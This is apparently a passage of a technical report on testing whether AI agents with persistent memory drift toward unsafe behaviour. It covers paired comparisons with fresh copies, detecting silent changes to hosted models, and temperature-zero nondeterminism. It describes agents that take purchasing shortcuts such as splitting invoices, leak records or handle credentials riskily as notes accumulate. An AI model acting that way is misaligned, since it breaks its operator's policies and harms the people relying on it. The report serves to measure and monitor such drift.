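The researchers argue that the false alarms raise the measured rates equally at every checkpoint and so can't cause the upward trend. They infer this from the kinds of error, because their audit doesn't report error rates by checkpoint. The inference is plausible for some errors, such as objections to standard office procedures, but less so for mistakes about retrieved records, since a larger memory may supply more records to get wrong. The credential experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use a judge, and its rates also rose.

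### Why "unsafe with memory, safe without" is a biased count

A perfect grader would still leave a difficulty in the first two conditions of the rule. Suppose memory has no effect, and each arm violates on 10% of runs, independently of the other. The treated arm is unsafe while the fresh copy is safe with probability

$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.10) = 0.09$$

In 9% of pairs, the treated arm is unsafe and the fresh copy is safe, which looks as if memory had caused the violation. In another 9%, the fresh copy is unsafe and the treated arm is safe. Both arms are unsafe in 1% of pairs and safe in 81%.

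The 9% figure holds only if every probe has the same chance of failure. If both arms always fail on the same tenth of the probes and never on the others, their results never differ and the false count is zero. Real probe sets fall between these two cases, so at this violation rate chance would produce a false count of at most 9% on average.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) report this kind of false count in *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own output. They count the problems that a model could solve before training but not after. When they ran an untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero, 9 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. Counting only the new failures would have wrongly suggested that training had damaged the model on 9 problems.

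Al-Tawaha and colleagues' third condition is a good reply, because a chance violation usually contains nothing from memory and so shouldn't pass the tracing test. Their human audit supports this. There were 94 more unsafe replies with memory than without, so at least 94 pairs must have been unsafe only with memory. The human annotator accepted just 81 as memory-induced, so tracing removed at least 13 pairs and left a count below the plain difference between the arms. When a human applied the rule to that sample, it didn't exaggerate the effect of memory, although the judge counted 161 pairs, including false alarms.

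Tracing works well for leaks, because a leaked fact appears in both the memory and the reply. A fresh copy can't leak a patient record it has never received, so few apparent leaks arise by chance. Value drift may leave no such evidence. If the purchasing assistant has become more willing to accept split invoices, its reply may read only "Order placed." A grader who requires matching text would miss the effect, but if any related note is accepted as evidence, the grader might count a shortcut as drift because a note about splitting orders was in the assistant's context, even though the assistant would have taken the shortcut without it.

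The second reply to the objection is that constant noise can't produce a rising trend. If neither arm's behavior changes, the false count should be about the same at 200 emails as at 2,000. This reply is strong, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose the fresh copy stays at 10% while the treated arm goes from 10% to 19%. With independent runs and equal risk on every probe, the one-sided count goes from 9% to 17.1%. The count greatly overstates the effect on each date but slightly understates the rise, giving 8.1 points when the true rise is 9.

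The reply has two limits. On 40 probes, a rise from 5% to 15% is only four more violations, so the Enron trend is weaker evidence than the trend on the synthetic streams, where a rise from 10% to 40% would mean 12 more. The one-sided count can also rise while the overall violation rate stays the same. Suppose the fresh copy always fails on the same four probes out of 40, and the treated agent, as it gathers notes, stops failing on those four and starts failing on four others. The one-sided count rises from 0% to 10%, though the agent still fails on four probes. Memory has changed the agent's behavior, but it would be wrong to say that the agent commits more violations.

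### Subtracting the mirror-image count

The remedy is to count the reverse cases as well, where the fresh copy is unsafe and the treated arm is safe, and subtract them. Let $a$ and $f$ be the violation rates of the treated arm and the fresh copy, $b$ the share of pairs in which both are unsafe, $m$ the share unsafe only with memory, and $r$ the share unsafe only without it. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
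a &= b + m \\
f &= b + r \\
a - f &= m - r
\end{aligned}
$$

The pairs in which both arms are unsafe cancel, and what remains is the contrast. This holds whether or not the runs are independent, and whatever the mix of easy and hard probes. In the running example, with independent runs and equal risk on every probe, the figures are:

| | Start | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Treated arm's violation rate | 10% | 19% |
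| Fresh copy's violation rate | 10% | 14% |
| Unsafe only with memory | 9% | 16.3% |
| Unsafe only without memory | 9% | 11.3% |
| Difference | 0 points | 5 points |

A tester who counted only the cases that were unsafe with memory would report an effect of 16.3% on day 60, more than three times its actual size.

Paired results also allow a simple significance test, McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that agree. If memory has no effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes 8 failures and breaks 1 success. The net gain is 7 tasks, or 35 percentage points, and nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. The same test gives about 61% for the untrained model of Xu and colleagues, which had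 9 losses and 6 gains, so it provides no evidence of a change.

Publishing the number of changes in each direction lets readers calculate the net change. *FutureBench* (2026) reports both numbers for a comparison of prompts on 902 questions designed to tempt models into repeating a false answer. Changing the prompt led DeepSeek-V3 to adopt the false answer on 22 questions where it previously hadn't, and to stop adopting it on 5. The 22 new false answers are 2.4% of the questions, but the net increase is 17, or 1.9 percentage points.

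Sometimes there are few or no wrong-to-right changes to subtract from the right-to-wrong ones. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 75 questions with and without accurate, relevant memories that didn't settle the answer. The model answered 72 questions correctly (96.0%) without the memories and 58 (77.3%) with them. Of the 72 correct answers, 14 (19.4%) became wrong. Since 72 minus 14 is 58, no wrong answer became right. At most three could have, because the model got only three wrong without the memories, but 14 against at most 3 is still a clear result. All 14 new errors also followed the memory, which makes it less likely that extra text of any kind would have had the same effect.

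If the rule includes tracing, subtracting all the reverse cases from the traced cases could make the effect look too small. In a reverse case, the fresh copy is unsafe and the treated arm is safe, so the treated arm has no unsafe reply to trace and the third condition can't be applied. Testers can subtract before tracing, or they can run a placebo in which they take two runs of the fresh copy, label one "with memory," and show the grader a memory that neither run received. Any case that passes all three conditions is a false positive, and the rate of false positives shows how much of the real count to discount.

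### When effects cancel

Subtraction removes chance disagreements, but it can also remove real ones that offset each other. Memory might make the assistant more willing to split invoices and less willing to buy from unknown suppliers, leaving its average rate of shortcuts unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found a similar pattern in models compressed to lower numerical precision. Roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the overall score didn't show how many answers had changed.

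Counting disagreements in both directions without subtracting seems like a natural solution, but Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that it is very insensitive. They study whether a patient's demographic description alters the decisions of a medical agent, and the mathematics is the same for memory. For a single probe, let $p_A$ and $p_F$ be the two arms' probabilities of a violation. The probability that one run of each disagrees is

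$$\frac{2p_A(1-p_A) + 2p_F(1-p_F)}{2} + (p_A - p_F)^2$$

The fraction is the average rate at which each arm disagrees with itself, plus the square of the effect. A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 1 percentage point to it.

Their simulations also show that subtraction can miss shifts that go in opposite directions. The signed test detected a 10-point shift 94% of the time when it went in the same direction in all 300 simulated cases, but only about 5% of the time, roughly its false-alarm rate, when it went up in some cases and down in others. This is a reason for a drift study to run each probe many times in both arms and to report related groups of probes separately, so that a rise in split invoices and a fall in purchases from unknown suppliers would both be visible.

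Another approach is to reduce chance disagreements by using the same random numbers in both arms. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an ordinary second run, which draws new random numbers, from a run that changes the input but reuses the original ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shares random numbers between two models in a similar way. If memory left every next-token probability unchanged, two arms with shared random numbers would pick the same tokens. But even irrelevant notes shift the probabilities slightly, so some chance disagreements would remain. Researchers also need control over how the software picks tokens, which they have with open weights but often lack with a hosted model.

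### What the contrast leaves open

A contrast of 5 points doesn't mean that memory caused 5 particular violations in every 100 probes and played no part in the rest. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how little the two rates reveal about single cases. The share of probes on which the agent would be unsafe with memory and safe without it, with everything else equal, lies between

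$$\max(0,\; a - f) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a,\; 1 - f)$$

If both arms have a 10% violation rate, the share of cases in which memory causes a violation could be anywhere from 0%, if memory never changes the outcome, to 10%, if it causes every violation in the treated arm and prevents every violation the fresh copy commits. In the running example, the range is 5% to 19%. The share equals the 5-point contrast only if memory never prevents a violation. That is doubtful for a purchasing assistant, because its notes may include a manager's complaint about an unapproved order, which could deter it from placing another.

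The comparison also tests the memory as a whole. To find out which notes matter, testers have to change part of the memory and keep the rest. *ConMem* (2026) tests one memory at a time, comparing replies with and without it on a relevant question, an irrelevant one, and one where circumstances have changed so that relying on the memory would be risky. *Memory Contagion* (2026) instead compares an agent that reads a biased store with one that reads a clean store, so both agents have a memory and only its content differs.

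The purchasing assistant's testers could delete "Split large orders to avoid delays" from a copy of the day-60 snapshot and repeat the probes. If the rate fell from 19% to 15%, the line would account for 4 of the 5 points with the other notes in place. If the rate didn't fall, the line could still matter, because another note might contain similar advice. The testers would then have to delete both notes to see the effect.

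The amount of text could also explain the drift. In the credential experiment, the agent's risky note stayed the same while routine conversations accumulated around it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text diluted the safety instructions, and that repeated talk of configurations and services made handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these two effects because all the added text was routine conversation of the same kind. Adding an arm with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would help.

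Nor does the contrast reveal whether the agent's values have changed or it has simply learned facts that the fresh copy lacks.

Finally, the comparison measures change from the fresh copy, which may itself behave badly. In the human audit of the email agents, 83 of the 855 replies without memory (almost 10%) were unsafe. If the purchasing company tolerates shortcuts on at most 2% of probes, a fresh copy that takes them on 14% fails that standard, and so would an assistant that matched it perfectly. A difference from the fresh copy can also be an improvement, as when an agent remembers a correction and stops repeating a mistake. To decide which differences are harmful, testers need a standard from outside the experiment, such as the company's purchasing policy, and they have to score both arms against it.

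## Model changes made by the provider

The provider of a hosted model can change it at any time. Comparing an agent with a fresh copy controls for such a change only if the change applies equally to both.

### What can change behind a fixed name

Programs reach a hosted model through an endpoint, an address where one provider offers one model under one name. Many endpoints are tied to a particular version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users have no practical way to check that the model behind an endpoint stays the same.

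The provider may train the weights further, for example to block a newly discovered way around the model's safety training. It may also store them at lower numerical precision to save money. New serving software or different chips can shift the next-token probabilities slightly even if the weights are identical. A provider can add hidden instructions ahead of the operator's own, or a filter that blocks some replies after the model has written them. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A provider may also change how it routes requests, sending some to a lighter model at busy times or picking a variant according to the request.

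A provider may also retire the model during the study. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used five OpenAI models, four of which were unavailable by January 2024. Requests to a retired model usually return an error, but if the provider redirects the model's name to another model, requests keep working. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, even though the old name included a version number. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, noticed a change in the answers and then found the redirect in the company's public changelog. Before day 1, testers should look up any retirement date the provider has announced, and then keep reading its changelog until the study ends.

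### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse, although the model names did not change. Anthropic describes the faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). From August 5, the routing system sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A load-balancing change on August 29 increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

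The other two faults began on August 25. A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies. A code change also exposed an error in the compiler, which translates the serving code into instructions for the chips. This error sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It depended on how many requests the server was processing together and on other unrelated details, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

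Request length matters for a drift study because the treated arm's requests are longer. The routing fault had some connection with length, because it wrongly sent requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for million-token contexts. But Anthropic broke down the affected requests by platform, not length, so its figures don't show whether agents with long notes were affected more. Its account doesn't connect the other two faults with length.

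At its worst, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service but less than 0.0004% of those made through Google's, so testers should send both arms through the same platform. They should also start a new session for every run, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as holding all three to strict standards of equivalence. In an April 2024 statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered similar complaints about Claude's performance. He said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that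 he saw nowhere drift could happen. The three bugs reported in 2025 all arose in the systems around the weights, so a fixed model file isn't enough to keep performance constant.

The faults also went unexplained for weeks. According to Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A drift study running that August would have collected a month of affected data without warning. Testers who log the time, platform and model name of every request can at least identify the affected runs afterwards.

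The quality problems in March and April 2026 came from Anthropic's agent software, including the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium, then reversed the change on April 7. On April 16, it added an instruction limiting final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and withdrew it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Testers can guard against both kinds of change by fixing the version of the agent software and setting the reasoning level themselves.

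A third change could have affected the treated arm alone. From March 26, the software cleared the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant this to happen once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A purchasing assistant that waits two hours for a manager's approval would trigger the bug, while a fresh copy that finishes a probe in three minutes would not. Probing a snapshot in a new session would avoid the bug in both arms. But until the fix on April 10, the working assistant could have written poorer notes, which would stay in its memory.

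### When the fresh copy cancels a change

In the running example, the fresh copy's shortcut rate rose from 10% to 14%. Suppose a model update on day 35 caused this rise and would have added the same 4 points to the treated arm whatever its notes contained. The update then doesn't affect the 5-point contrast on day 60, and the testers don't need to know about it.

The contrast does change if the new version uses notes differently. Let $Y_v(M)$ be the shortcut rate of version $v$ with notes $M$, and $Y_v(\varnothing)$ its rate without notes. The effect of the notes on that version is

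$$C_v(M) = Y_v(M) - Y_v(\varnothing)$$

If $C_{\text{new}}(M)$ differs from $C_{\text{old}}(M)$, the contrast changes on the day of the update even though the notes are the same. The day-60 contrast still correctly measures how the notes affect the current model, but it would be a mistake to attribute its entire difference from the day-30 contrast to new notes.

AgingBench, the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, shows how differently two models can use the same history. In one condition, the agent had its whole history in context and answered questions about facts from the early sessions. With eight sessions of history, gpt-4o-mini answered 93% of the questions correctly and gpt-6-luna 100%. With 50 sessions, they answered 8% and 94% correctly. Replacing the first model with the second would therefore have raised the score by 7 points with the short history and by 86 points with the long one.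 A routine update would probably have a much smaller effect, since these two models are far apart in ability. The effect also depends on the memory design. When the agent searched its history and read only the best matches, the two models scored 58% and 62% after 50 sessions.

An update can also change the notes themselves if the updated model writes them. Zhu and colleagues tested this with paired runs of 50 sessions. In one run of each pair, they replaced the model that wrote the memory, starting at session 30, and kept the model that read it and answered the questions. In the other run, they kept both models. They then compared how many of the facts in memory after session 8 remained at session 50 in each run. The table shows the extra loss after the replacement, in percentage points. A negative number means the agent kept more facts with the new writer.

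| Type of memory | gpt-6-luna to gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the model manages itself | 18 | −21 | −1 | 0 |
| Summaries | 24 | −3 | 22 | −5 |
| Repeated consolidation | −1 | 7 | 64 | −4 |
| Seven designs that store items and search them | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |

The largest loss came when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a memory that Haiku 4.5 had been consolidating. This upgrade lost 64 points more of the stored facts than leaving Haiku 4.5 in place did. Zhu and colleagues explain that the memory usually moves toward what the new model would have kept on its own, and a model that is better overall may keep less. Designs that store separate items and search them barely changed. One of the seven was bound to change little, because it stores the raw history and no model writes its memory.

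The losses varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation was 25 points for the 18-point loss, across 18 simulated histories, and 50 points for the 24-point loss, so the averages are poor predictors of what would happen to a single agent.

In a drift study, a loss like this would appear only in the treated arm, because the fresh copy has no notes to rewrite. From the comparison, testers could correctly attribute the change in behavior to memory. But the memory would have changed because the provider replaced the model that writes the notes, and testers might wrongly blame the agent's experience at work. AgingBench counts only lost facts, but a new writer could also change the agent's conduct by dropping a standing request, such as the one about repair contracts.

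If the provider serves the two arms differently, the contrast between them is wrong even for a single day. Running the probes in random order doesn't help if the difference depends on the request itself, for example if long requests go to other servers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI charges double the normal input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 input tokens, while Claude's price is the same at every length. Testers can easily keep both arms on the same side of a price step, though the step doesn't prove that the provider uses separate servers for long requests. If a memoryless copy padded with neutral text to the length of the other arm's requests behaves like an unpadded one, length-based routing is unlikely to explain the contrast.

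### Detecting changes from log-probabilities

Early attempts to track hosted models compared their scores on sets of tasks. Dima and colleagues recount that Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in 2023, comparing releases of each several months apart, and found that performance improved on some tasks and worsened on others. The work drew attention to how much a model could change under a familiar name, but OpenAI had openly labeled the releases as different. The comparison also took thousands of queries, too many to repeat every hour.

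The 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues reduces the test to a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and a reply of one token. Some endpoints return, along with the reply, the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, meaning the logarithms of their probabilities. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages:

1. Send the prompt $N$ times in each of two periods, and record the log-probabilities.
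2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's values within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.

With $n$ tokens, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the averages for token $i$ in the two periods, the statistic is

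$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 in the first period and −0.45, −1.50 and −3.05 in the second. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so $S$ is 0.10. The tester then uses a permutation test to check whether 0.10 is more than chance would produce. The tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculates $S$ again. If only 3 of 1,000 of these splits give a value of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that something changed.

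To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some further, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The test could detect a single step of further training on one example. It also reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024. A 100-question algebra test did so only when about one weight in 16 was removed, and a method that compares longer samples of text only when half were removed. Every method had difficulty detecting small changes made through an adapter.

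The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Across all the alterations, this was 0.92 for the log-probability test, 0.88 for the algebra test and 0.67 for the text comparison. The margins of error of the first two overlap, so the log-probability test's main advantage over the algebra test is cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with algebra questions.

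The researchers then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests using an ordinary p-value at the 5% level would have produced about one false alarm a day for each endpoint. They instead compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next 24 and raised an alarm only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of roughly 2.7 on average.

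The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real, or how many changes the strict rule missed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

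The 37 alarms amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If all were real and arrived at a steady rate, a 60-day study on a typical endpoint would have about a 13% chance of including at least one. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at several other providers. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no alarms in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. This result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that a dated OpenAI model will stay the same.

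### Detecting changes from near-ties

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found them on 23% of the working endpoints at OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Their 2026 method needs only the model's reply. It uses what they call border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

Before a model's output becomes probabilities, each token has a raw score. Let $d$ be the gap between the two highest scores and $T$ the temperature. If all the other tokens are far behind, the probability of the leading token is

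$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

At an exact tie, $d$ is 0 and each token has a probability of 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small change in the weights widens the gap by 0.02. The table compares a tied prompt with an ordinary one whose leading token was already ahead by 2.

| Temperature | Tied prompt: leading token before and after | Ordinary prompt: leading token before and after |
|---|---|---|
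| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 88.1% → 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | almost 100% → almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | almost 100% → almost 100% |

Lowering the temperature magnifies the gap, because the formula divides $d$ by $T$. It also makes the model pick its favorite more consistently, which hides small changes whenever there is a clear favorite. Chauvin and colleagues combine the two effects in a signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens and a small change $\varepsilon$ in the gap, its square is

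$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\right)^2$$

For a tied prompt, $p(1-p)$ is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. For any other prompt, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero. Rounding and small variations in the calculation make exact ties common enough to find, though they should otherwise almost never occur.

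A tester finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. At every later check, the tester sends five of them three times each and compares the answers with the reference. If prompts that used to produce two answers about equally often now each give the same answer all three times, the model has probably changed. With an unchanged model, one such prompt would give three matching answers a quarter of the time, but all five would do so only about once in a thousand checks.

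On altered open models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 by the same measure as before, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The best alternative that also uses only replies reached 0.61 at that cost. The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight, including the Mistral redirect. The redirect is one of the few cases with outside confirmation, which comes from the changelog entry.

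### What neither detector can identify

An alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not why or whether the change matters for the probes. New weights, a different chip and an added hidden instruction can all produce the same signal. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Such a change may have no effect on whether an agent accepts split invoices.

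The absence of an alarm can also be weak evidence that the model is unchanged. Both methods look only at the first token of a reply to a very short prompt, so they can miss a change that appears later in a reply. They can also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have encountered it about once every five days, and a single odd reply barely changes an average.

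Using the letter "x" as the prompt also causes a problem for drift studies, because it resembles the fresh copy's short request more than the treated arm's long one. If a provider changed only the servers that handle long requests, the monitor would not detect it. Testers can add a second monitor with a fixed prompt about as long as the treated arm's full input. Dima and colleagues' detector covers later parts of the reply, because it compares features such as vocabulary and emotional tone across large samples of generated text. But they developed it to tell whole models apart, so it may miss a small update.

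### What to do after an alarm

The testers should first rerun the probes on the fresh copy and the most recent memory snapshot, and compare each one's scores with its scores from before the alarm. If neither set of scores has changed by more than chance would explain, they can continue the series and report the alarm.

If the scores have moved, the testers should split the series at the date of the alarm. The contrasts before and after it each remain valid for the version that was running, but a single trend line through both would mix the update with any drift. In the running example, suppose the treated arm took shortcuts on 12% of probes on day 30 and the fresh copy on 10%. After the update on day 35, the testers run the day-30 snapshot again:

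| | No notes | Day-30 notes | Day-60 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 12% | not available |
| New version | 14% | 18% | 19% |

The contrast rose from 2 points on day 30 to 5 on day 60, but only 1 point of that increase comes from notes changed after day 30. The update accounts for the other 2, because the day-30 notes produce a contrast of 4 points on the new version. Establishing differences this small would take thousands of runs per cell. The remaining point could come from the agent's later experience or from the change of writer, since the new version wrote the notes from day 35. To separate these two effects, the testers would need a paired run like those in AgingBench, with the old version still available to write the notes.

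When a provider announces a retirement in advance and both versions are available for a while, testers can run both arms on both versions on the same day, using the same grader and supplier pages. This fills all the cells for the current notes. Before the old version is retired, they should also run every saved snapshot on it, including on probes planned for later, because they can't collect those results afterward.

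If a fault is temporary, the testers can discard the affected checkpoints and repeat them from the snapshots once the provider has fixed it. They can't repair the working agent as easily, because it may have saved notes based on faulty answers. If they have a snapshot of the agent from before the fault, they can replay the later work from there and compare the resulting memory with the working agent's.

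Researchers can also move the study to weights they host themselves. Open weights alone don't solve the problem, since most of the changes Chauvin and colleagues suspected in 2025 were to open-weight models served by other companies. If the original model is closed, its replacement may follow the same notes differently. Researchers can carry the notes over because they are text, but have to start a new series with both arms on the new model. When a study is likely to outlast the provider's support for a model, it is safer to run a self-hosted pair of arms alongside the provider-hosted pair from the start.

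## Why the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero

Even if the testers host the model themselves, check the hash of its weights and send the fresh copy the same probe 50 times at temperature zero, the replies may differ. At this setting the model always picks the token with the highest calculated probability, but the calculated probabilities vary slightly between runs. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, that variation can change which one is picked.

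### From a rounding error to a different token

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every addition. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, Horace He illustrates this with numbers that have only three significant digits. In that format, the sum of 1,000, 4 and 4 depends on which numbers the computer adds first:

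$$
\begin{aligned}
(1000 + 4) + 4 &\;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000 \\
1000 + (4 + 4) &\;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010
\end{aligned}
$$

The exact answer is 1,008. In the first line, rounding discards each 4 separately, while in the second the two 4s together are large enough to change the rounded result. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that
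 adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1.0 in BF16 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, divides a model's sums among many cores. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

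A server processes requests together in batches to save time, and the size of the batch can change how it computes sums. A large batch gives each core enough work to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. In the example above, one core working from left to right would get 1,000. Two cores, one holding the 1,000 and the other adding the 4s, would get 1,010. The batch size depends on how many other requests the server has at that moment, which testers on a shared server can neither see nor control.

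Besides load, the way a server divides up a sequence of tokens can change the order of its sums. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server that processes 150 tokens of a prompt at once groups its sums differently from one that processes 100 and then generates the other 50 one at a time. This matters for agents because each request repeats the conversation so far, and the server may either reuse its stored calculations for the earlier part or redo them.

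Even a server with a single user can give varying answers. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one prompt alone on an Nvidia H100 GPU and got different texts. They traced the variation to the default software for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. When they switched that software off, the variation disappeared. At the 280th token, one candidate's score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, and another candidate took first place. That drop of 0.125 is the smallest difference BF16 can represent between numbers of that size.

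Most tokens are not at risk of changing. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in log-probability between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions in text from three small models. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, so the leading token there was at most about 10% more probable than the next. Moving to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.06 in BF16, enough to change which token led at many of these positions. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when batches changed on single GPUs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved.

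The agent should therefore answer fairly consistently on a probe where it firmly declines the split invoices, but not on one where it is nearly undecided. Testers can't simply drop the undecided cases, because those are where a small change in the agent's leanings affects its choices most.

Long replies have more chances to diverge. If each token changes with probability $p$, independently of the others, a reply of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere with probability

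$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, that is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. When Cooper and colleagues applied this formula to the gaps and shifts they had measured, its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the observed rates, which is close for such a simple model.

### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weights model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 replies. At token 103, where the replies give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City."

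The engineers then replaced the relevant kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical. Since the model and prompt were the same in both tests, this is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the differences.

Both birthplaces are correct, so outputs with different text can still give the same answer. Final answers change less often than the text does. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server, the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Qi and colleagues report that changing the batch altered the tool call on 2 of 188 requests.

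To measure the effect on benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights at temperature zero in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each setting in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16. The scores varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The table shows the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

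| Number format | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 |

The 9-point figure is large partly because the test has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, more than 90% of the problems produced diverging texts in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The BF16 score still moved by only about a point, presumably because gains and losses largely canceled. The two models that don't write long reasoning varied less on AIME in BF16, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 points.

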